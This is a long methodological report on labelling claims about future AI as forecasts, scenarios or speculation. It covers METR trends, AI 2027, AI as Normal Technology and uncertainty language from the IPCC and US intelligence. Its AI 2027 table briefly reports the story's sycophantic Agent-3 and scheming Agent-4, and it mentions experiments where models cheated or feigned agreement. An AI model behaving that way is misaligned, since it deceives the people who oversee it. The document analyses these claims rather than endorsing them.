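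A claim's level depends on how far into the future it extends. A claim about METR's figure 90 days from now is at Level 2, because the rival models give nearly the same forecast and the measurement error is roughly known. The same claim about the end of 2028 is at Level 3, because analysts can list the models but have no agreed way to weight them. A claim about 2040 may well be at Level 4, because progress by then could have causes that nobody has thought of.

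Disagreement alone doesn't make uncertainty deep. If one forecaster gives an outcome a 60% chance and another gives it 70%, both forecasts are at Level 2, and future results can show who was better calibrated. Sarma and colleagues recommend finding out whether experts differ about facts, theoretical models or values, which they consider more useful than pushing for consensus. They report that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. This suggests that they disagree about theoretical models, which more data may not resolve quickly.

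### Choosing a label

There are four ways to treat a claim about a distant date when the rival models diverge.

One way to handle the disagreement is to average the models into a single forecast. For the end of 2028, the ordinary average of METR's three projections is about 13,400 hours, and the geometric average is about 2,900. None of the models produces either figure. A better method is to put a probability on each model. Suppose a forecaster gives the 89-, 131- and 196-day doubling times weights of 20%, 50% and 30%. The first two lead to more than 1,000 hours, so she gives that outcome a 70% chance, ignoring other errors. With weights of 10%, 30% and 60%, the chance is 40%. This is a legitimate forecast if she publishes her weights and reasons, but it rests on her judgement as well as METR's measurements, and the claim record should include both.

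Another option is to give a separate projection for each model of the trend. This shows what each projection assumes, without inventing probabilities. But readers will probably pick the projection they like or treat them all as equally likely, as Schneider warned about climate scenarios.

A scenario needs an account of what happens to things like chips, money or research, and changing a curve's doubling time doesn't supply one. The OECD's four curves would lack one too without their narratives. Calling the projections scenarios is therefore wrong, even though it sounds cautious. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to use forecasts to structure scenarios and not to optimise around a single estimate. This is good advice, but a predicted date is still a forecast when planners prepare for other dates as well.

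The last option is to withhold a label until the dispute is over. This discards useful information, because the reader usually knows what the author asserted and which models support it. It makes sense only when the claim's wording is too vague to classify.

For claims based on a fitted trend, the best default is one projection per model once the models diverge by more than the measurement error. Until then, a forecast with a wide range is better. The claim's wording still determines its form. Someone who writes that AI "will" handle 37,700-hour tasks by the end of 2028 has made an incomplete forecast, and the record should read "forecast in form, evidence supports only a projection". The claim isn't speculation, because it extends a measured trend.

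The dispute matters only if it changes the answer. All three of METR's rates give more than 160 hours at the end of 2028, so the choice of period doesn't undermine a forecast of 160 hours. The forecaster still has to allow for the curve levelling off, which she can do by giving the outcome a probability below 100%.

### Can anyone demote a forecast by disputing it?

If disagreement can reduce a forecast to a set of projections, a company or campaigner who dislikes a forecast has an incentive to create some. The number of critics and the strength of their feelings therefore shouldn't count. A dispute should change the label only if it passes four tests:

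1. The critic proposes a specific alternative, such as different data, another period, another curve, a change in a driver or a better measure.
2. The alternative explains the existing measurements about as well as the original, preferably including some that played no part in fitting it.
3. It changes the answer to this claim, at this date, by more than the forecaster's stated range.
4. The forecaster hasn't already answered it.

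"Nobody can predict AI" fails the first test. The logistic curves of Jin and colleagues fail the second as an objection to METR's trend because they weren't fitted to time horizons. The error in METR's fitting code was real, but a 20% correction is too small to pass the third test against a forecast of 5 to 20 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and the curves did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. But their revised horizons differ most from METR's for models with horizons below 15 minutes, so they give little reason to relabel a claim about 2028. Moss's accelerating curve passes the first three tests for claims about 125-year tasks, and METR's reply in the comments only partly answers it.

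The same tests apply to people who defend a trend. A laboratory can't dismiss Moss's curves by saying that the exponential has always held, because his curves fit most of the same history. It also can't excuse a failed forecast by saying afterwards that the trend was disputed, because the claim record has the original wording and date.

A forecaster can also keep the label by widening her range or lowering her probability to allow for the rival model. This makes the claim less precise, but it then reflects the disagreement. The second test will still cause arguments, because "about as well" has no agreed threshold and a patient critic can usually find a curve that fits. It helps to require the critic to state what the alternative predicts for the next few months, since a curve chosen only to cast doubt will often fit the next measurements badly.

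## Two documents classified claim by claim: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025 two groups published long accounts of the future of AI that seem to contradict each other. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI surpasses people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. This section applies the same standard to both, because readers who find one persuasive will be tempted to judge the other more strictly.

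### What kind of document AI 2027 is

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through a series of models. Agent-3 becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027. Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, secretly works against the company. After this leaks to the press in October, the story splits into "race" and "slowdown" endings. Separate supplements give the modelling and arguments behind the dates.

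Kokotajlo and colleagues call AI 2027 a scenario that represents their "best guess" and say their goal is "predictive accuracy", but they also say it depicts one of many possible futures. Up to October 2027, the story is a forecast in narrative form. It isn't an exploratory scenario by Spaniol and Rowland's questions, because a scenario needs real alternatives beside it and the two endings share everything up to that point.

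That doesn't mean its authors expect every event in it. A story with this many steps is very unlikely to come true in full, and they give probability distributions only for a few milestones. Seven claims show how much the parts differ:

| Claim | Form | Evidential basis | Label and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, reaches 85% by mid-2025 | Forecast without a probability | Benchmark trend | Incomplete forecast, supported |
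| A superhuman coder arrives in 2030 (Lifland's median; 80% range from 2026 to after 2050) | Forecast | METR's trend, a benchmark, judgement | Forecast, weakly supported: several inputs are guesses, but he published them |
| If the trend keeps speeding up, AI could do software tasks that take people years by March 2027 | Projection | METR's trend and an assumed acceleration | Projection: the result follows only for some rates of acceleration |
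| China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 | Forecast without a probability | Judgements about spying and company security | Incomplete forecast, weakly supported: there are reasons to expect an attempt, but not in that month |
| Superintelligence follows the superhuman coder within nine months | Conditional forecast; five times faster or slower is "plausible" | Estimates of research time and of how much AI shortens it | Forecast in form, speculation in evidence: nobody has shown that the speedups compound this far |
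| Agent-3 tells people what they want to hear, and Agent-4 schemes against them | Best guess, one hypothesis among several | Experiments in which models cheated or feigned agreement | Weakly supported for Agent-3, speculation for Agent-4 |
| Superhuman AI has a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution within a decade | Forecast without a probability or a measure of impact | The claims above | Incomplete forecast, no better supported than the claims it needs |

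AI 2027 itself calls its account of how Agent-4's goals develop "best-guess speculation about LLM psychology". It also warns that its forecasts through 2026 are much better grounded than what follows, because after that AI starts to speed up AI research in the story.

### The timeline model

The second claim in the table comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement on when a superhuman coder will exist. It defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The definition is precise, but only the company could check whether an AI met it.

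Their simpler method starts from METR's figures. In March 2025 the best public model had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and they put the doubling time at 4.5 months. They then had to choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose 10 years of working time and Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, an 80-fold difference.

They also had to choose the shape of the curve. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

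D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave most of the weight to two possibilities: a constant doubling time, and one that shrinks by 10% at each doubling. Putting their central estimates into the formula gives these times:

| Each doubling takes | Weight (Lifland / Jurkovic) | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to a 1.5-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 45% / 40% | 37 | 29 |
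| The same time | 45% / 50% | 73 | 45 |
| 10% more time than the last | 10% / 10% | 168 | 71 |

For Lifland's threshold, the choice between the first two rows changes the date by three years. The model repeatedly draws most of its inputs from wide ranges and collects the resulting dates. The original version kept the 15-minute starting horizon and the 10% change at each doubling fixed. Lifland began letting the rate of acceleration vary in May 2025.

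The model then adds about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies' internal models are better than their public ones. Finally, it shortens the whole period because AI helps with the research. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and that part of this speedup would come before the coder existed. With these adjustments, both forecasters got a median of 2027.

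Lifland prefers a second method. It starts with the date when AI roughly matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work. One gap is handling large codebases, and another is working without automatic feedback. His central estimates for the gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress. Most of these estimates are judgements, since nobody has data on how long such gaps take to close.

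Finally, each forecaster adjusted for factors that neither method includes. Lifland's median became 2030 and Jurkovic's 2028, while three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. The story's date of March 2027 is earlier than all of these.

The projection in the table can be checked with the same formula. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 and first doubles in 4.5 months, with each later doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, it reaches about 38 hours, or one working week, after two years. Reaching about two working years by then would require a first doubling of four months and a 15% reduction each time. Help from AI in research could make up some of the difference. But a reader can accept that "the trend continues to speed up" without accepting that task lengths will reach years.

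### titotal's criticism

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* lists the objections and answers them.

The most important objection is to the weight given to the accelerating curve. Like the OECD's accelerating curve, which uses the same 10%, it reaches infinity at a fixed date, here after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, at the end of 2028. That date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so it would be the same even if the best model of March 2025 could only do tasks that take a billionth of a second.

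Lifland answers that anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also give the accelerating curve a lower probability, because the arguments for acceleration are stronger for long tasks. That is reasonable, but it implies that the acceleration comes from a judgement about when it starts and not from the measurements.

He has two arguments for expecting faster-than-exponential growth at all. The first is that METR measures a task by how long it takes people, so an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point be faster than exponential for such an AI to exist. The second is that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do, so moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should take less new ability than moving from one minute to two.

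The first argument is valid, but it assumes that AI will surpass people at tasks of every length, which is a large part of what the forecast is supposed to establish. It also doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right rate. The second argument would apply even if AI never surpassed people, and future measurements could test it. The AI Futures Project concedes that its thinking on this was underdeveloped in April 2025, but it would now put the probability of acceleration above 45%.

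titotal also ran the model backwards, and it described the past badly. According to the model, AI's contribution to research a few years earlier had made progress slower than it would have been with no AI at all. The cause was a mistake in the code. Halfway to the superhuman coder, AI should have been speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.87, but the program used 3.06. Correcting this alone moved the median by nine months.

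Another complaint was about a graph published on the website and on social media. Readers could easily take its rising curve for the model's output, but it was a separate illustration with an error of its own. The authors apologised, but pointed out that the curve had set a harder target for AI in 2025 than the model did.

Addressing these problems and others raised by Peter Johnson moved the simpler method's median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. None of that change came from news about AI. The correction is large, but the new median is still well inside the original 80% range of 2025 to 2039. The claim therefore remains a forecast, with weaker support than its first readers had reason to think. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies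 substantially on intuitive judgment".

titotal's broadest objection was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little empirical or conceptual support. Lifland replied that some decisions depend on a date whether or not anyone models it. A student choosing law school pays a high cost now for a career that AI might cut short, and if she ignores the question she is in effect assuming that AI is far off. He is right about the decision. But needing a number doesn't improve the evidence for it, and a classification has to describe the evidence.

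### How the press presented it

Alexander's announcement of the project, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". On the page for *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, a podcast by the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) describe the project as a report on the "hypothetical evolution of AI". That description sounds like an exploratory scenario and omits the aim of predictive accuracy.

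Later coverage erred in the other direction. When the authors released a new model, the Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* accuses the Guardian, the Independent and others of substantial errors, mainly comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one.

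The most likely year is the mode, or peak, of the distribution. The median is the date with half the probability on each side. AI forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the median later without moving the mode. After Lifland's May 2025 revision, for example, the simpler method had a mode of 2027 and a median of February 2029. A journalist who took the mode from one article and the median from another would report a two-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed.

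AI 2027 is partly to blame, because it put the year in its title and its authors' medians in a footnote, and its website had no prominent clarification until November 2025. The authors' expectations also moved later during 2025, so the newspapers were right about the direction of the change but wrong about its size.

### The grades for 2025

People can score the story because it contains dated numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the speed of real progress as a percentage of the speed in the story, so 50% means half as fast. The overall figure was about 65%, which the project revised to "more like 75%" in July 2026.

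| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on how the graders combined 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. They averaged within each category first so that computing power wouldn't dominate. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Their reason for preferring the lower figure is sensible, since the main doubt is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Choosing the less flattering number also helps their credibility.

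The grade for time horizon growth depends heavily on which record of the original prediction is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical model run where the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at 66% of the pace in the faulty graph.

The worst-performing measure was how much AI speeds up research on AI software. The graders had revised their estimate of the starting point after a METR trial in which experienced programmers took longer when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. One grader explained on Second Thoughts, an AI newsletter, that the low grade mostly reflected this revision, not slow progress during the year. In a reply to another reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) called the grade arguably too harsh.

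#### What a pace below 100% shows

Progress at 65% of the predicted pace is evidence against the story's dates. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, or December 2027 to May 2029. At 75%, the period would run from August 2027 to late 2028. In February 2026, the graders allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff and estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

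It counts much less against Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own forecasts, because both expected slower progress than the story describes. Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028. The story reaches that milestone 23 months after publication, while 2028 begins 33 months after publication and ends 44 or 45 months after it. His median therefore implies a steady pace of about 50% to 70% of the story's, and Lifland's median of 2030 implies less than 40%. By that rough measure, AI in 2025 progressed about as fast as Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland expected.

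Neither grade is much evidence about the later chapters. Revenue, computing power and benchmark scores in 2025 continued existing trends, whereas the events of 2027 depend on AI making AI research several times faster. Research speedup, the only measure that bears directly on this, was behind schedule and badly measured. Dividing the dates by 0.65 also assumes that every chapter is delayed by the same proportion. That would make the intelligence explosion in the story two years late, but it won't happen at all if AI never speeds up research enough.

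The numbers AI 2027 gives for 2026 will be a better test. By the end of that year in the story, AI is making software research 1.9 times as fast, and the leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Even then, the graders doubt that anyone will be able to say with much confidence whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have kept revising their forecasts since *AI 2027*. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published later that year, they have since moved their dates slightly earlier and become somewhat more confident in them. The milestone has also changed, and comparisons with the old dates have to allow for this. It is now an "automated coder", AI so useful that the leading company would rather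 lose its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

### AI as Normal Technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they aren't claiming that AI will have little effect. They write that "AI is normal technology" is a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it, and only the prediction can be a forecast.

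Much as Sarma and colleagues do with their three stages, they separate progress in AI methods from useful products and from adoption, so they can accept fast progress in methods and still expect slow economic change. Their main claims sort as follows:

| Claim | Form | Evidential basis | Label and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's economic and social transformation will take decades | Forecast without a probability or a measure | History of electricity and computing; surveys of AI use | Incomplete forecast, supported |
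| AI will spread slowly in fields where errors endanger people | Forecast without a probability or date | Failures of earlier tools; regulation | Incomplete forecast, supported |
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections | Negative forecast without a date | Argument that people are already near the limit | Incomplete forecast, weakly supported: nobody has measured the distance to the limit |
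| Nor will it at persuading people to act against their own interests | Negative forecast without a date | The same argument | As above, and harder to score |
| More and more human work will consist of directing and supervising AI | Forecast without a probability or date | Analogy with the automation of physical work | Incomplete forecast, weakly supported |
| Governments should build resilience and avoid drastic measures against superintelligence | Recommendation | The claims above, and values | No label |

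The second claim has the most direct support. One example in "AI as Normal Technology" is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this give hospitals a reason to adopt such tools slowly, but they don't show how well a much better tool would spread.

#### The analogy with electricity

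For the first claim, Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else, which gained them little. Productivity rose decades later, after they redesigned buildings and jobs around many small motors. Computers also took a long time to raise measured productivity. The pattern doesn't seem to depend on one accident of history, so it passes the test that Armstrong and colleagues apply to analogies.

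The argument is weakest in assuming that AI belongs with these cases. A factory had to be rewired for electricity, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue that professionals, including doctors, already use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this by distinguishing how many people use AI from how much they use it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share of working hours is the right kind of evidence, because productivity depends on hours of use rather than the number of users. But the survey is more than two years old, so the claim needs a newer figure before anyone relies on it.

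A second objection is that the decisive events in AI 2027 happen inside one company, which keeps its best models to itself and uses them for research, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms wouldn't delay them. To dispute this scenario, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their claims about the limits of capability and of AI research, for which they have less evidence than for slow adoption.

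#### Later statements

In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated that "normal" doesn't mean trivial or predictable. That November they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen for the magazine Asterisk. The five agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, roughly AI that can replace people across cognitive work. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future.

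In the claim record, the prediction of decades of gradual change now depends on strong AGI not arriving soon, and most of the disagreement with AI 2027 is about how likely that condition is to hold. The joint article also makes it harder to treat either document as a refutation of the other. A slow rise in productivity through 2027 would fit both, at least until the later chapters of AI 2027.

### Claims that something will not happen

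"AI will not outperform trained people at forecasting elections" is as much a claim about the future as "AI will outperform them by 2028", so it also needs an outcome, a date, a probability and evidence. Writers often leave these out of negative claims, perhaps because denying a dramatic prediction doesn't feel like making a prediction.

A date matters even more for negative claims than for positive ones. One success would refute "AI will never do this", but no number of failures would confirm it. "AI will not do this by 2030" can be either confirmed or refuted. A negative claim also becomes less likely to be true as the period it covers grows. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, "it won't happen" has a 90% chance of being true over one year and a 35% chance over ten (0.9¹⁰).

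Past experience often supports a claim that something won't happen within a short period, because most dramatic changes don't happen in any particular year. It gives much weaker support to a claim that something will never happen, which needs an argument about a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor offer one for election forecasting. Some error is unavoidable because chance events affect the result, and they think the best human forecasters are already close to the minimum. Some minimum certainly exists, but the argument also depends on people being close to it. Without a measurement, that claim rests mainly on Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement.

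*AI as Normal Technology* also needs to specify what would count as evidence against its claim about persuasion. It discounts experiments in which an AI talks people into giving a small bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. That is fair, but researchers can't ethically persuade volunteers to do themselves serious harm, so the evidence that would refute the claim may come only from crimes and accidents.

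A flaw in the argument for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. titotal showed that the AI 2027 model had errors and that its accelerating curve had little support. These flaws don't show that a superhuman coder won't exist by 2030, and titotal, who declined to offer an alternative model, didn't claim they did. A commentator who cites the critique as proof that AI 2027 is decades too early is making a new forecast without evidence.

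Most negative claims are easy to rewrite as forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about elections could become: "There is a 75% chance that by the end of 2029 no AI system will have beaten a team of top human forecasters, by a Brier score margin of at least 0.02, in a public tournament with 200 or more geopolitical questions." The numbers are illustrative. Someone could score this version in January 2030, and until then anyone who disagreed could give their own probability.

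## Reporting a classification, checking it and revising it

A policymaker who reads "weakly supported forecast" in a briefing will want to know which part of the claim is weak, and what would have to happen before she should change her plans. A usable entry therefore gives the label, the reason for it, the weakest step and what would change it, along with the original wording and a date. Here is one for Anthropic's claim about tasks that take weeks:

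| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "In 2027, AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks" (Anthropic, June 2026), if task length keeps doubling at the recent rate |
| Label | Projection, supported for software tasks at 50% success |
| Reason | Anthropic works out what follows if the trend holds, without a probability that it will hold. The result follows with a doubling time of either four or seven months. |
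| Weakest step | METR measures mostly software tasks, but the claim is about tasks in general |
| What would change the label | Anthropic gives a probability (the claim becomes a forecast), or researchers find similar horizons in other office work (the support extends to that work) |
| Warning sign | The best 50% horizon is still below about 46 hours in June 2027 |
| Classified | October 2026, for review when METR publishes longer tasks |

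The warning sign is based on the growth needed to reach a horizon of two working weeks, or 80 hours, by December 2027. Anthropic puts the horizon at 12 hours in about March 2026, so reaching 80 takes 2.7 doublings in 21 months, or one every 7.7 months. At that pace, the horizon passes 46 hours in June 2027. Nobody can reliably check whether it has until METR or someone else builds longer tasks.

The warning sign has its own row because it would cast doubt on the claim's condition without changing the label.

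Many officials will see only a sentence or two of the entry. A short version could read, "If METR's trend continues, AI will succeed about half the time on two-week software tasks by the end of 2027. Anthropic hasn't said how likely the trend is to continue." Cutting the condition to save space could lead readers to mistake the claim for a forecast, as people did with RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario.

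### The climate and intelligence standards

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts also have to tell officials how sure they are, and both professions have written rules for it. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets separate scales for confidence and likelihood in climate assessments. Confidence runs from very low to very high. Authors judge it from the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and from how far experts agree (low, medium or high), and they must not treat it as a probability. Likelihood is a probability, which they put into words using a fixed table.

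Authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. If they can't measure a quantity, or don't understand what drives it, they give neither a likelihood nor a confidence level and only describe the evidence and the agreement. They also mustn't write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

Under these rules, many forecasts of AGI would have no probability, which is too strict for classifying other people's claims. A forecaster's 30% is worth recording even if her evidence is limited, because someone can score it later. The classifier can write "limited evidence" beside it.

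The rule on conditional findings suits AI better. Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to grade their certainty about a cause and its effect separately. For Anthropic's claim, a reader could have high confidence that a four-month doubling time would lead to AI completing two-week software tasks in 2027, and much lower confidence that the doubling time will last.

American intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually called ICD 203. It requires analysts to distinguish information from their assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on one assumption, they have to name it and explain how the judgement would change if the assumption were wrong. They also list signs that would change the judgement, and explain whether it differs from what they published before. In the entry above, METR's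 measurements are information, continued doubling is an assumption and the 2027 date is a judgement.

The IPCC's system is more useful when experts dispute a trend, because a reader can see whether they disagree or have little evidence. ICD 203 is better for finding the weakest step in an argument and deciding what to watch. Neither sorts claims by form, so a classifier still needs the labels "forecast", "scenario" and "speculation".

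Both systems can confuse people. According to *Confident, likely, or both*, critics say that IPCC authors apply their scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. ICD 203 bans analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely". The US National Intelligence University (NIU) reports that such sentences had confused senior readers.

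The same word can also mean different things in the two systems:

| Probability | IPCC's main scale | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | About as likely as not (33–66%) | Unlikely (20–45%) |
| 60% | About as likely as not (33–66%) | Likely (55–80%) |
| 85% | Likely (66–100%) | Very likely (80–95%) |

### How people read probability words

Even the people who write an estimate may not agree on what it means. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recalls an American intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

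Fixed definitions haven't solved the problem. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the authors intended. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the average estimate in Budescu's research was 62%.

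Professional forecasters also vary in what they mean by "likely". *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took the word to mean 50% or less. This may be because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high to someone standing on the slope. Forecasters of AI catastrophes might use "likely" the same way.

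*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested ways of helping readers interpret probability words. The researchers showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports. One group saw only the words, a second could click through to a table of definitions, a third could hover over a word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Only the brackets helped substantially. The ranges given by participants who saw them overlapped with ICD 203's by 66% on average, compared with 32% for words alone. One reason tables don't help is that people rarely open them. In an earlier climate study, participants clicked the link about one time in eight.

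The scoring was harsh, though, because it penalised participants for giving a narrower range than ICD 203's. A participant who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60%, although that range is entirely within ICD 203's 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, rescored the answers without that penalty. The overlap rose to 82% with brackets and 51% with words alone, so brackets still improved agreement.

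Negative words such as "unlikely" can also make scientists seem to disagree. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "unlikely" with "there is a small possibility" in an experiment with 481 people in the UK. Both phrases suggested a probability of around 20%, but 48% of participants thought a scientist who used "unlikely" disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22% for the other phrase. When asked to pick a sea-level rise that fitted the phrase, 60% of those who saw "unlikely" chose one that no climate model had produced, compared with 11% of those who saw the other phrase. In another experiment, participants perceived more scientific agreement when they saw a numerical range than when they saw "unlikely".

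An official who reads that AGI by 2030 is "unlikely" may dismiss it as a fringe idea when the forecaster meant a 25% chance. The classifier should therefore include the forecaster's own number, either next to the word or instead of it. If the forecaster wrote only "unlikely" and didn't say which scale she was using, the classifier should quote the word and leave the probability blank.

### Checking whether two readers agree

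A label isn't much use if another careful reader would have chosen a different one. To check for this, two people classify the same claims separately and write down their answers before discussing them. Mastrandrea and colleagues give climate authors similar advice, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

Suppose two readers classify 50 claims (the figures are invented):

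| First reader's label | Second reader: forecast | Second reader: scenario | Second reader: speculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 15 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Scenario | 3 | 14 | 3 | 20 |
| Speculation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 18 | 14 | 50 |

They agree on 15 + 14 + 9 = 38 claims, or 0.76 of the total. Some of that agreement would occur even if they had assigned their labels at random. The first reader used "forecast" for 20 of the 50 claims and the second for 18, so by chance alone both would choose it 0.40 × 0.36 = 0.144 of the time. Doing the same for the other labels and adding up gives

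0.144 + 0.144 + 0.056 = 0.344.

Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the readers achieved:

κ = (0.76 − 0.344) / (1 − 0.344) ≈ 0.63.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With only 50 claims, the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.81, so this test can't distinguish a mediocre procedure from a very good one.

The 12 disagreements are more informative than the score. Six are between forecast and scenario, three in each direction, so neither reader favours one label. The readers probably need a clearer rule about form, for example for a story that its author calls a best guess. The other six involve speculation, and the second reader chose that label in five of them. She seems to demand stronger evidence than the first reader. They could fix this by agreeing on a few examples of the weakest evidence that still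 counts as support for an essential step.

Two of the disagreements may not be real. The first reader called the claims forecasts and the second called them speculation, but a claim can have the form of a forecast and only enough evidence to count as speculation. It would be better to ask readers to classify each claim by form and by evidence, and to calculate a separate kappa for each classification.

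Kappa is misleading when nearly every claim gets the same label. If two readers each call 48 of 50 claims forecasts and disagree on four, they agree on 92% of the claims. Chance agreement is slightly higher, so kappa is just below zero. The test set therefore needs plenty of claims of each kind. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right, since both readers may have made the same mistake.

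### Matching labels to decisions

Different kinds of claim suit different decisions. Suppose a ministry is about to sign a ten-year contract for software maintenance. A forecast can help with timing. If there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most of the work by 2030, the ministry may want the right to leave the contract that year.

Scenarios are better for testing whether the contract would work in different futures. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the UK government wants departments to ask whether a plan still works in each scenario, where it fails and which adaptations come up repeatedly. The ministry might find that the contract fails both when AI makes the work almost free and when the supplier raises its prices after a chip shortage. A clause that allows the price to be renegotiated every two years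 would help in both cases.

Speculation shouldn't affect the contract, but it can help the ministry decide what to monitor. If an essayist claims that models will soon invent a new way of learning, the ministry can assign someone to look for early evidence.

Sarma and colleagues think officials should also use forecasts, mainly to structure scenarios. They think forecasts have had little influence on decisions partly because an official given a 20% chance of an event can't tell from it whether her policy would change that chance.

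The objection is that this discards useful probabilities. Suppose the ministry can afford only one of two preparations, which cost the same and would prevent equal losses. One is for a future with a 40% chance, the other for one with a 2% chance. A planner who treats both only as scenarios has no reason to prefer the first. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* says more generally that policymakers have to make assumptions about how likely scenarios are as well as about their consequences.

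Sarma and colleagues give another reason to keep the probabilities. They warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Estimating how likely the catastrophe is helps to limit spending on such precautions. An official can follow the advice about scenarios and still keep the probabilities.

### When to review a label

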